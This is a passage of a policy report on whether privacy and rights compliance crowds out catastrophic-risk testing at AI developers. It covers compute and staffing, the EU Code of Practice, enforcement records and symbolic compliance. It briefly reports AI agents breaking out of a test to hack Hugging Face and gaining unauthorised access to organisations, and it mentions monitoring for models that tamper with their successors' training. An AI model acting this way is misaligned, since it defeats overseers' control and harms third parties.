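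Fairness and product-safety tests need more computing power, though usually far less than tests of what a model can do when it works alone. One bias benchmark mentioned earlier has 58,492 questions. If a model produced 500 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per answer, the benchmark would take about 29 million tokens. Suppose a cyberattack evaluation has 100 tasks, the model attempts each one ten times, and each attempt takes a million tokens. That comes to a billion tokens, about 34 times as many. The Code of Practice accordingly requires computing budgets large enough for long runs, for several runs at once, and for repeating tests that fail because of software bugs.

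A firm that skipped the bias benchmark would therefore save little computing time. Evaluators are much more likely to lose computing time to training the next model or serving paying customers, both of which use enormous amounts. Buying more chips takes months, but managers can reassign the ones they have within hours. If evaluators have too few, managers have probably given priority to something else.

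### The days before a release

If the launch date is fixed, spending more money cannot add days between a model's completion and its launch. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including time to design or adapt a test, fix its faults, run it and analyse the results. Commercial pressure can shorten testing periods, but privacy work would shorten them only if testers had to wait for it.

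The assessments usually do not have to draw on the same staff, time or computing power. The developer from the earlier example could write its DPIA on the chatbot's memory while other staff test the model for help with weapons. If the DPIA takes 15 business days and the weapons tests take 20, doing both at the same time takes 20. The privacy staff can also start months earlier, because they need to know what the chatbot will store and for how long, and they can learn that before the model is finished. Evaluators can run lighter tests during training, but they need something close to the final model to judge its full abilities.

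A late discovery could upset this schedule. If privacy staff find that the model repeats people's addresses and engineers retrain it to stop, evaluators may have to repeat some of their tests, since retraining can change how the model behaves in other ways. Whether the privacy problem takes time away from the evaluators then depends on whether managers are willing to move the launch date. If they keep it, the evaluators have less time, whereas postponing the launch by three weeks gives them three more weeks to look for dangers.

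Some rules keep paperwork on catastrophic risk from using up the days before a launch, which leaves more time for testing. Under the Code, a provider acting in good faith can submit its full model report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report first. A new model that is no more dangerous than an assessed one needs fewer tests. Anthropic publishes its main risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model, although it also publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

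### Who signs off a release

Executives' time is the hardest resource to expand, and the largest developers all involve senior people in decisions about catastrophic risk. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are good enough. It can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections, but under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee systemic risk management. They and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also receive any important changes to the governance framework.

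At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's catastrophic-risk policy, approve each risk report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

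Google says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models, while other forums and central risk experts review the applications built on them. Privacy questions about a chatbot's memory seem more likely to go to the application reviewers, which would leave the model reviewers free to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. The governance section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives much less detail. Its single paragraph covers legal, compliance and safety reviews and names no person or committee. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called this section "thin".

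Specialised posts can relieve some of the pressure on executives. A Responsible Scaling Officer can read every test result and bring the chief executive only the difficult questions. But the chief executive still has to understand those questions well enough to decide whether to delay a valuable product, and may be dealing with investors, customers and a lawsuit in the same week. Privacy matters also take some of the chief executive's time, especially if a regulator is threatening a large fine. Outsiders do not know how much, because these companies do not publish the agendas of their release meetings.

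Team sizes would help show how far testers depend on shared staff, but OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and Anthropic's governance rules don't give headcounts. Anthropic does promise to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version leaves out something important. But many of these readers may never have run an evaluation, so the figure doesn't show how many people do the testing.

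### What the assessments cost

Official estimates suggest that one privacy assessment is cheap. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that economists working for California estimated its new risk assessment rules would take each affected business 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. They expected the work to take 18 to 36 hours in each later year.

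Rinehart considers the estimate too low. A business that hired consultants at $148 an hour would pay $17,760 for the same 120 hours. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and two of them produced estimates of 400 to 580 hours for the first year. These answers are weak evidence because the chatbots had no records from real companies. The official figure is a rough average for thousands of Californian businesses, and a frontier developer with many products could easily need several times as long.

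The available estimate for frontier developers covers the time needed to answer the government's questions, but not the testing needed to produce the answers. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of advanced models send it information every quarter. It estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Business groups objected that this estimate was far too low.

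For a rough comparison, suppose a developer assigns five people to each of the Code's four main risks for the 20 days of testing the Code recommends, at eight hours a day. They would work 5 × 20 × 8 = 800 hours per risk, or 3,200 hours altogether, excluding computing power and outside experts. That equals the first-year work on about 27 Californian privacy assessments at the official estimate, or between five and six at the chatbots' highest figure. The team size is an assumption, and a real developer might use three people or thirty.

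On these figures, abolishing a single privacy assessment would free very little time for a major evaluation, even if everyone who worked on it could switch to the evaluation. A company that does dozens a year would free more time, but mostly that of lawyers and compliance staff. Some other privacy duties take more engineering time. California's economists estimated that a business using automated tools for significant decisions would need 240 to 360 hours of programmers' work to comply with the rules on notices and opt-outs. Programmers could be more useful to evaluators than lawyers, but they would spend those hours changing products, which the assessments themselves do not require.

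### Does the Code of Practice protect catastrophic-risk work?

Commitment 8 of the Code comes closest to a rule against crowding out. Providers that sign the Code promise to decide who is responsible for systemic risk (Measure 8.1), give those people suitable resources (Measure 8.2), and encourage a healthy attitude to risk among them (Measure 8.3).

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility into four parts. A board committee might oversee the whole process, while the head of research manages the risks from new models. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and an internal auditor checks whether it is adequate. Under the Code's recommended arrangement, the monitoring executive must not also run research or product development, because they would then have to choose between spending a month testing a model and meeting their own launch date.

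Measure 8.2 requires the provider's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. The resources must be "appropriate" for the systemic risks the models pose. This standard helps catastrophic-risk evaluators because it depends on those risks, regardless of the company's other obligations. A developer could not justify testing a model for only three days by saying that its staff were busy with DPIAs.

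In practice the protection is fairly weak. Measure 8.2 sets no minimum budget or number of staff, and does not forbid moving people to other work. Providers must describe in their safety frameworks how they have allocated responsibility, but the Code does not require them to state how many people or how much money each responsible person has. The Code's appendix on evaluations is more specific. It sets a period of 20 business days and requires adequate staffing and computing power, though a regulator still has to judge what is adequate.

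Official guidance has focused on other questions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, mainly covers Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification, and covers Measure 8.2 in less depth. The Code is also voluntary, so a developer that has not signed it has made no promise about resources, although Article 55 still requires it to evaluate its models.

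Measure 8.2 does not reserve the resources for work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control either. When providers identify systemic risks, they must also consider risks to privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. If a provider concludes that its model poses a systemic risk to privacy, the people working on that risk have the same claim to resources as the biologists working on weapons risks.

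Article 38 of the GDPR also requires a company to give its data protection officer, who monitors its compliance with data protection law, the resources needed for the job. A company that obeys both rules cannot take resources that one team needs and give them to the other. It has to hire more people, delay a product or take resources from work that neither rule protects, such as advertising.

### Work that serves several duties

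Some tasks can help both to protect privacy and to reduce catastrophic risk. OpenAI runs a single information security and privacy programme to protect customers' data, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An attacker who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Requiring two people to approve access to a sensitive server can protect a customer's medical questions and make the model harder to steal.

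Incident reporting overlaps too. Suppose an intruder used a developer's model to break into the developer's network and copied the model's weights and a million conversations. The developer would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR, and the Code would require a report to the EU's AI Office within five days. The reports would differ, but both would depend on the same access logs and investigation into how the intruder got in. OpenAI has one response plan for many types of AI safety incident, and decides after investigating whether the law requires a report.

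Good records of training data can help with both kinds of assessment, although someone still has to check them for each purpose. A privacy specialist needs to know whether the data include hospital records. A biologist testing the same model may want to know whether they include papers on how viruses spread, and the Code requires providers to give evaluators information about relevant training data.

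A new privacy duty adds less work if the firm already does part of it for another purpose. In the earlier example, a duty required 1,000 hours, 30 of which came out of catastrophic-risk evaluation. If security staff already needed 300 of the 1,000 hours for their own access logs, the duty would add only 700 hours. With the same assumptions about hiring and staff time, evaluation would lose 700 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 21 hours.

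DPIAs and FRIAs overlap much more. In *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, Pandit and Rintamäki (2024) compared the conditions for a DPIA with 25 high-risk uses of AI listed in the AI Act and found that 22 require a DPIA and the other three may, depending on the circumstances. Under Article 27 of the Act, a FRIA may complement a DPIA that already covers some of the same issues.

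The bank in Lyon could therefore start its FRIA from the DPIA on its loan-scoring tool. The DPIA would already describe the tool's purpose, the data it uses, the applicants it affects and many of the risks to their rights. The bank would still have to add details such as staff supervision and complaints, and look for unfairness that has little to do with personal data. Pandit and Rintamäki suggest that an organisation can either use an existing DPIA in the FRIA or do the two assessments together. The Catalan data protection authority has worked on a joint model, and the AI Act requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire with an automated tool.

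A combined assessment works best when the same organisation controls the data and uses the AI system, as the bank does. The model's developer saves less work, because it rarely has to carry out a FRIA. It may benefit indirectly if banks, insurers and public bodies all start asking it for the same information, since its staff could then write one set of answers.

### Deleting user data and detecting misuse

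Deleting conversations can hamper misuse investigations no matter how many staff a firm has. The GDPR requires some deletion, because companies may keep personal data only as long as they need it.

Automatic deletion can remove records that a company needs to detect misuse. Google lets users of its personalised AI features have their activity deleted automatically. It also monitors its products for misuse after launch, partly by analysing logs. A user might ask in January how to grow bacteria, in April how to dry them and in July how to spray fine powders. If auto-delete removed each conversation after three months and left no other record, an investigator in July might see only the question about powders. All three conversations together would give the investigator good reason to worry.

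A company can reduce this conflict by checking conversations as they happen. It could use an automated filter to flag the January question and keep it longer, while deleting millions of ordinary ones. It could also record that an account had caused concern without storing everything its owner wrote. The GDPR sets no single deadline for deletion, so a company can keep data longer if it has a lawful basis and a good enough reason. But the filter would have to recognise the January question as suspicious when it was asked, which is difficult because many biology students ask the same thing.

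In the Code of Practice, the European Commission warns that companies may lose or overwrite information about an incident before they realise it has happened. The Code requires providers to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, but they must also respect other EU laws, including the GDPR, when they do so. Deciding which conversations to keep is a normal part of a DPIA, and the people who write it will decide better if they talk to the misuse investigators first.

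Catastrophic-risk work can create privacy work. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or by the AI systems themselves. The searches could reveal an engineer stealing a model, or a model tampering with its successor's training. They would also monitor staff systematically, which would probably require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for employees in Europe.

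## Do firms put legally enforced duties ahead of the most severe risks?

A firm that cannot do everything at once has good reason to start with the duties it would be punished for neglecting. Premise 2 of the crowding-out argument is that AI developers put privacy and rights duties first because authorities and courts enforce them better. Economists have a standard model of this problem, which also shows when stricter enforcement of one duty would not reduce a firm's work on another.

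### The multitask model

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the model in 1991, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In it, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. A school, for example, can measure its pupils' test scores but not their curiosity. If it pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test practice and less on everything else. The school may do better to pay a flat salary, even though that gives teachers no extra reason to work hard.

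To apply the model to AI, put a regulator in the employer's place and a developer in the worker's. In a simplified version, the developer puts effort *p* into privacy assessments and effort *c* into catastrophic-risk evaluation, at a total cost of

*p*²/2 + *c*²/2 + *kpc*

The squared terms mean that each extra hour is harder to find than the last. The number *k* measures how far the two tasks compete. It is 0 if they share nothing and approaches 1 if they share almost everything. The developer keeps adding effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it gains. If *P* is the gain from a unit of privacy work, including the fines it avoids, and *C* is the gain from a unit of catastrophic-risk work, then *p* + *kc* = *P* and *c* + *kp* = *C*. Solving for *c* gives

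*c* = (*C* − *kP*) / (1 − *k*²)

Suppose *k* is 0.5, *C* is 10 and *P* is 8. Catastrophic-risk effort is then (10 − 4) / 0.75 = 8. If privacy regulators become stricter and *P* rises to 14, catastrophic-risk effort falls to (10 − 7) / 0.75 = 4. If *k* is 0 instead, it stays at 10 however strict the privacy regulators are. If legislators also strengthen the catastrophic-risk duty so that *C* rises to 16, with *k* at 0.5 and *P* at 14, catastrophic-risk effort rises to (16 − 7) / 0.75 = 12.

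So a stricter privacy duty reduces catastrophic-risk work only if the two tasks compete, and a stricter catastrophic-risk duty can then offset the reduction. If one task makes the other easier, for example because both use the same access logs, *k* is negative and stricter privacy enforcement increases catastrophic-risk work. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving the measurable task to one worker and the unmeasurable task to another. Developers do roughly this when they put privacy lawyers and weapons testers on separate teams.

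*C* can also come from sources other than the law. A developer may test for weapons risks because its staff care about them or because a disaster would ruin the company. These motives increase testing, but privacy enforcement can still reduce it when *k* is large. Privacy work and weapons testing draw on few of the same specialists but many of the same senior executives, so an enforcement gap would probably affect executives' attention much more than laboratory work.

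### The maximum penalties

The table compares the highest penalties for some of the duties described earlier. Where EU law sets both a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, the higher one applies. The last column shows the maximum penalty for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Duty | Maximum penalty | Limit at $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: carrying out a DPIA | €10 million or 2% | $400 million |
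| GDPR: basic principles, such as having a lawful basis | €20 million or 4% | $800 million |
| New York City: bias audits of hiring tools | $500 for a first violation, up to $1,500 for later ones | The same |
| Digital Services Act: risk assessment | 6% | $1.2 billion |
| AI Act: banned practices | €35 million or 7% | $1.4 billion |
| AI Act, Article 55: systemic risk | €15 million or 3% | $600 million |
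| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same |

In Europe, the maximum fine for neglecting catastrophic-risk evaluation is one and a half times the maximum for neglecting a DPIA. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the AI Act maximum, which covers all the duties of general-purpose model providers. The GDPR's higher maximum of 4% applies to faults that a good DPIA might have caught, such as training on personal data without a lawful basis, so developers still have a strong financial reason to do one well.

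California's figures fit the premise better. The developer in the table earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, so a single fine under SB 53 would hardly affect its budget. The penalties for discrimination don't fit the premise, because a New York employer that skips a bias audit risks a fine smaller than the audit's likely cost. However, each further day it uses the unaudited tool can count as a new violation, and a rejected applicant may also sue.

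### Privacy, discrimination and consumer cases

Maximum penalties matter less if authorities rarely impose them. Privacy regulators have had the longest time to act, and have acted against AI developers several times. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data at the end of March 2023. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, until OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI said the fine was almost 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned and challenged it in a Rome court, which suspended it in 2025.

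South Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for failing to report a data leak in time. Ireland's regulator took the social network X to court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop using some European users' posts to train its AI model, Grok. The Dutch regulator imposed a larger fine, €30.5 million, on Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition and does not train frontier models. Meta, which does train frontier models, received the largest fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion in 2023, but for transferring Facebook users' data to the United States.

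This record gives developers good reason to fear privacy regulators, but less reason to spend hundreds of extra hours on DPIAs. The cases were mainly about weak legal grounds, poor notices, an unreported leak and unlawful transfers, rather than missing or careless DPIAs.

Discrimination cases have cost developers very little in penalties. In 2022, the US Department of Justice accused Meta of using algorithms that showed housing advertisements to some groups less often than to others. Meta agreed to change its system and pay $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. Changing the system presumably took far more of Meta's resources than the payment did.

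Consumer harm has mostly led to private lawsuits. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, agreed to settle claims by families whose children had harmed or killed themselves after using the chatbots. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they tested such chatbots' effects on children. Given this record, a developer would probably worry more about suicide among teenage users than about data protection impact assessments or bias.

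### Europe's first year of enforcement

Europe had no comparable record on catastrophic risk before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and Premise 2 was most plausible until then. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, still prefers to discuss compliance with providers first. If that fails, the office can now demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, impose fines, and restrict or recall the model.

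The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, and a spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

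That figure does not show how many companies were asked about catastrophic risk. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Only some developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name, also had to answer questions about safety. Mätzler likewise reports extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives the correct number of companies, but most of them may have had to answer nothing about weapons or loss of control. The Commission skipped some advanced developers because it was already in close contact with them, so a developer that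 received no letter may still have the Commission's attention.

The safety questions covered protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access and monitoring how models are used after release. They followed serious incidents in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. By September the Commission was unusually blunt. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their house in order and said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

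In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the incidents. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, though legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments.

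These are questions rather than penalties, and a company can answer them without doing another test. But answering them takes up the time of lawyers and executives who would otherwise deal with privacy regulators. Virkkunen instead attributed the neglect of testing to competition. She said in Noovo Info's *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026) that worldwide competition was so fierce that companies did not seem to devote enough time and resources to testing.

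### Can a regulator tell whether a test was good?

In the multitask model, problems arise when the employer cannot measure one of the tasks. A data protection authority can easily check whether a DPIA exists and covers the required points. FRIAs should become even easier to check. Uuk explains that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a draft template, which deployers will have to use once it is final. A blank box in a form is much easier to spot than testers giving up too early when a model failed to design a pathogen.

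The Commission can examine a model itself as well as the provider's documents. Under procedural rules published on EUR-Lex, it may ask for the model's source code and weights, and for the same level of access as the provider's own employees. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal its testers' activity. Officials could use these powers to repeat an evaluation and find out whether the provider had missed something.

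Regulators need staff to do this, however. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety across the whole office at 40. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An office of the present size can examine a few models closely, but it will have to rely on most developers' own reports for most of their tests. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, raised the same problem in November and asked for the capacity to check evaluation results.

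The best surviving argument for premise 2 is probably that a developer might reasonably expect a regulator to notice a missing data protection impact assessment sooner than a shallow catastrophic-risk evaluation. The developer's quickest way to reduce the risk of a fine would then be to tidy up its privacy files, even with a higher maximum fine for catastrophic-risk failures.

### American enforcement

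Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it misdescribes its catastrophic risks or does not follow its own safety framework. These violations are easier for California's attorney general to check than the quality of a test. For example, a prosecutor who obtained internal emails could show, without knowing any biology, that a promised evaluation never took place. But a developer can avoid violations by promising less.

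California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A successful case could harm OpenAI far more, by damaging its reputation and making evidence public, than the fines in SB 53 would suggest.

The federal government has intervened more forcefully, without any law requiring catastrophic-risk evaluation. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that the result amounts to licensing, although the executive order behind the official framework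 calls the framework voluntary.

Losing 19 days of sales of a company's best models would worry its chief executive more than most fines. The closest privacy precedent is ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy, when OpenAI lost one national market and its business was much smaller. But the American interventions do not predictably reward good testing. If a developer does not know which findings will lead the government to hold back a model, it may test more to reassure officials, or avoid looking for results that would alarm them.

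### The dispute over the Code of Practice

The EU's rules for the most capable models put catastrophic risks ahead of privacy and rights, and rights groups fought that priority. This contradicts another assumption of Premise 2, that the law puts privacy and rights first.

The independent experts who drafted the Code of Practice divided risks into two lists from the start. Providers had to assess every risk on the main list, which at first included large-scale discrimination. Other threats to rights, such as privacy violations, were on a second list of "additional" risks. In March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to the second list and renamed that list "optional". According to Tech Policy Press, the optional list included threats to freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and dangers to democracy, the environment and financial stability.

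The drafters gave three reasons besides the argument that harm to rights depends on how other companies use a model. They said that other rules, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, dealt better with these risks. They also read the Act as covering only risks that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities, and discrimination does not require an advanced model. Finally, they wanted to make compliance easy by following the safety frameworks many companies already had.

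CDT replied that the other laws left gaps. A company that turns a model into a high-risk system has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by informing users. CDT argued that this company may be unable to remove bias from a model it bought, and that the model's developer may have no duty to try. CDT also pointed out that the Digital Services Act covers only very large platforms and search engines. ChatGPT has since come under the law, which narrows that gap for OpenAI, but the gap remains for a developer that sells its model only to businesses.

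Sixteen organisations and individuals joined CDT's protest letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning*. They argued that the Act requires developers to address systemic risks throughout a model's life, even when other companies also have duties, and that a model's reach matters under the Act as well as its capabilities. Legislators who had negotiated the Act raised similar objections in a separate letter. CDT also disputed the evidence for the claim about capabilities, citing research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

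The drafters' argument about downstream use is fairly convincing for hiring, where the employer chooses the tool and decides how to use its scores. It is much weaker for privacy. A model that has memorised someone's address from its training data is faulty before any customer uses it, and usually only the developer can clean the data.

The signatories answered the last argument by complaining that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. This bears directly on premise 2. Developers wrote those frameworks when the GDPR had been in force for years but the Commission could not yet fine anyone over systemic risk. If they were simply following enforcement, their frameworks should have started with privacy. They may have dealt with privacy in other documents, but they evidently did not need the threat of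 a fine to write policies on weapons and cyberattacks.

The final Code, published in July 2025, gave the protesters part of what they wanted. A provider that signs it must always treat the third draft's four compulsory risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) as systemic. The provider must also list other risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to privacy and non-discrimination. The provider decides which of these risks are systemic after considering whether each one is specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on the model. Those it judges systemic must go through the same analysis as the four, and the provider must decide whether they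 are acceptable before going ahead. It has to define levels of dangerous capability in advance for the four, but it may use different criteria for other risks if such levels are unsuitable.

Despite the word "optional", a provider must therefore consider privacy and discrimination, but it can conclude that they are not systemic risks, which it cannot do for biological weapons. This counts against any version of premise 2 in which regulation generally leads firms to address catastrophic risk last. It does not rule out a narrower version, because the provider must still carry out DPIAs under the GDPR whatever it decides under the Code.

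It also gives the opposite claim some support. If a team has three weeks before a release and must test for four risks, it has a reason to find that a fifth is not systemic. A privacy regulator could still intervene later, but people outside the firm might never see a weak finding on discrimination. It is not publicly known whether any provider has reasoned this way, because providers send their full model reports to the AI Office and publish at most a summary.

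One harm from the optional list has since become subject to the Act's highest fines. The European Commission now counts AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material, among the Act's nine banned practices. A provider can be fined up to 7% of its turnover, more than twice the limit for failing to evaluate whether a model can help with weapons.

Some groups that campaigned over the Code have worked on both kinds of risk. The Future Society and Pour Demain signed the 2025 letter in defence of fundamental rights. They also helped organise the November 2026 letter on catastrophic risk, which asked the Commission to follow up its information requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

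## Does checklist compliance replace judgement about risk?

A company can give a legal duty high priority and still fulfil it mostly by filling in forms. Premise 3 of the crowding-out argument is that such routines replace judgement about severe risks. Sociologists have studied for decades how companies turn legal duties into routines, mostly in the fields of discrimination and privacy. Their work is good evidence on how judgement about a risk can disappear from the process meant to control it. The crowding-out argument, however, depends on whether paperwork about one risk weakens judgement about another, and the work is weaker evidence on that.

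### How offices and policies come to count as compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, asked why so much inequality remained in American workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Her book *Working Law* (2016) argues that the companies a law is supposed to control end up shaping what the law means, a process she calls "legal endogeneity".

The process starts with a vague law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, but it doesn't define discrimination or tell employers how to prevent it. Personnel managers and lawyers have to work that out. Dobbin explains in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book, that they exaggerated the legal risk so that executives would pay for compliance measures. Companies wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened diversity offices and set up grievance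 procedures, and professionals copied these from one firm to the next.

Managers then apply their own reading of the law through these offices. Suppose a woman believes her boss denied her a promotion because of her sex. She complains to the diversity office, whose staff work for the company and want to keep it out of court. They may treat the dispute as a clash of personalities. If she sues, the company's lawyers present the office and its procedures as evidence of fairness. Judges at first only mention such procedures in their opinions, then treat them as relevant, and eventually some accept their mere existence as proof that the company did not discriminate. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use their complaint procedure.

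In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded whether the judge had examined the employer's policies and procedures or simply accepted them. On average, judges accepted about as many without scrutiny as they examined. Employers were much more likely to win when judges accepted policies and procedures without scrutiny, even after the researchers allowed for the type of claim, the court, the judge's politics and the employee's race and sex. This link was especially strong among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

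In one of the cases, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, the employer's harassment policy told employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The policy also did not promise to protect them from punishment for complaining. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do".

The statistics don't prove that employees lost because judges were uncritical. A judge who already thinks a claim is weak may not bother to examine the employer's procedures, and most complaints never reach a written opinion. Still, after this study it is hard to argue that courts reliably distinguish safeguards that work from those that don't.

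Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that some safeguards worked. Agreements in which federal contractors set targets and deadlines for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and were held accountable for the results, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, discusses when symbolic structures might be effective. The contractor research suggests they are more likely to work when someone outside the company checks results rather than whether an office exists.

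### Checklists in privacy departments

*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applied Edelman's theory to technology companies. It drew on interviews with privacy professionals, engineers, in-house and outside lawyers, and executives at firms that sell compliance software, as well as a survey, industry conferences and webinars for privacy staff.

In these companies, compliance often meant a checklist, a template, a training session or a published privacy policy. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying, "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". The employee was fairly sure the privacy team did not want to hold up new ideas, and said it had not stopped engineers from doing their work.

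The main loss was attention to the people whose data the company held. A DPIA is supposed to examine the risks to them, but a deputy general counsel told Waldman that many risk programmes concentrated on dangers to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and having to testify before Congress. The two kinds of risk often coincide, since a serious leak can hurt both the customer and the company. But a lawyer worried only about fines has little reason to look for a severe harm that is unlikely to come to light.

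Waldman later suggested, in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), that repetition makes the problem worse. Waldman argues that people who keep completing impact assessments come to believe that privacy law consists of completing documents. Legislators come to believe this too, so they write more laws requiring documents.

This research is better at showing how symbolic compliance works than how common it is. Waldman didn't count how many assessments were empty or measure how the empty ones affected users, and found many privacy professionals who fought hard for users. The Google interviews date from 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. European regulators have also been less deferential than the judges Edelman studied. Italy, for example, fined OpenAI partly over the training itself.

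### What auditors check

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why empty checks spread even when nobody intends to deceive. Auditors usually can't inspect all of an organisation's work, so they inspect its system for controlling that work. A hospital inspector, for example, can't watch every operation but can check whether surgeons record complications and whether a manager signs the records. Hospitals then learn to keep records that satisfy inspectors.

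Waldman describes an outside assessor's review of Google's privacy programme, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required after a 2011 settlement. The assessor concluded that Google's controls were effective enough, but the public version of the report cited little besides Google's own description of the programme and its answers to questions. An assessor who had followed one user's data through Google's systems would have learned far more, but at much greater expense.

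Michael Power thought that auditing could affect an organisation in two ways. In "decoupling", a few people produce the paperwork and everyone else carries on as before. In "colonisation", the audit changes the work itself, and staff begin to concentrate on whatever an auditor can verify. His 2004 pamphlet, *The Risk Management of Everything*, added that experts who fear blame protect themselves by relying on documented procedures instead of giving frank opinions. For example, someone evaluating an AI model might report that it passed every agreed test, but leave out their suspicion that the tests were the wrong ones.

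Power probably gives the best account of how premise 3 could come true, but drew mainly on British public services and corporate governance, and interpreted them without measuring how often judgement suffers.

### When privacy officers change decisions

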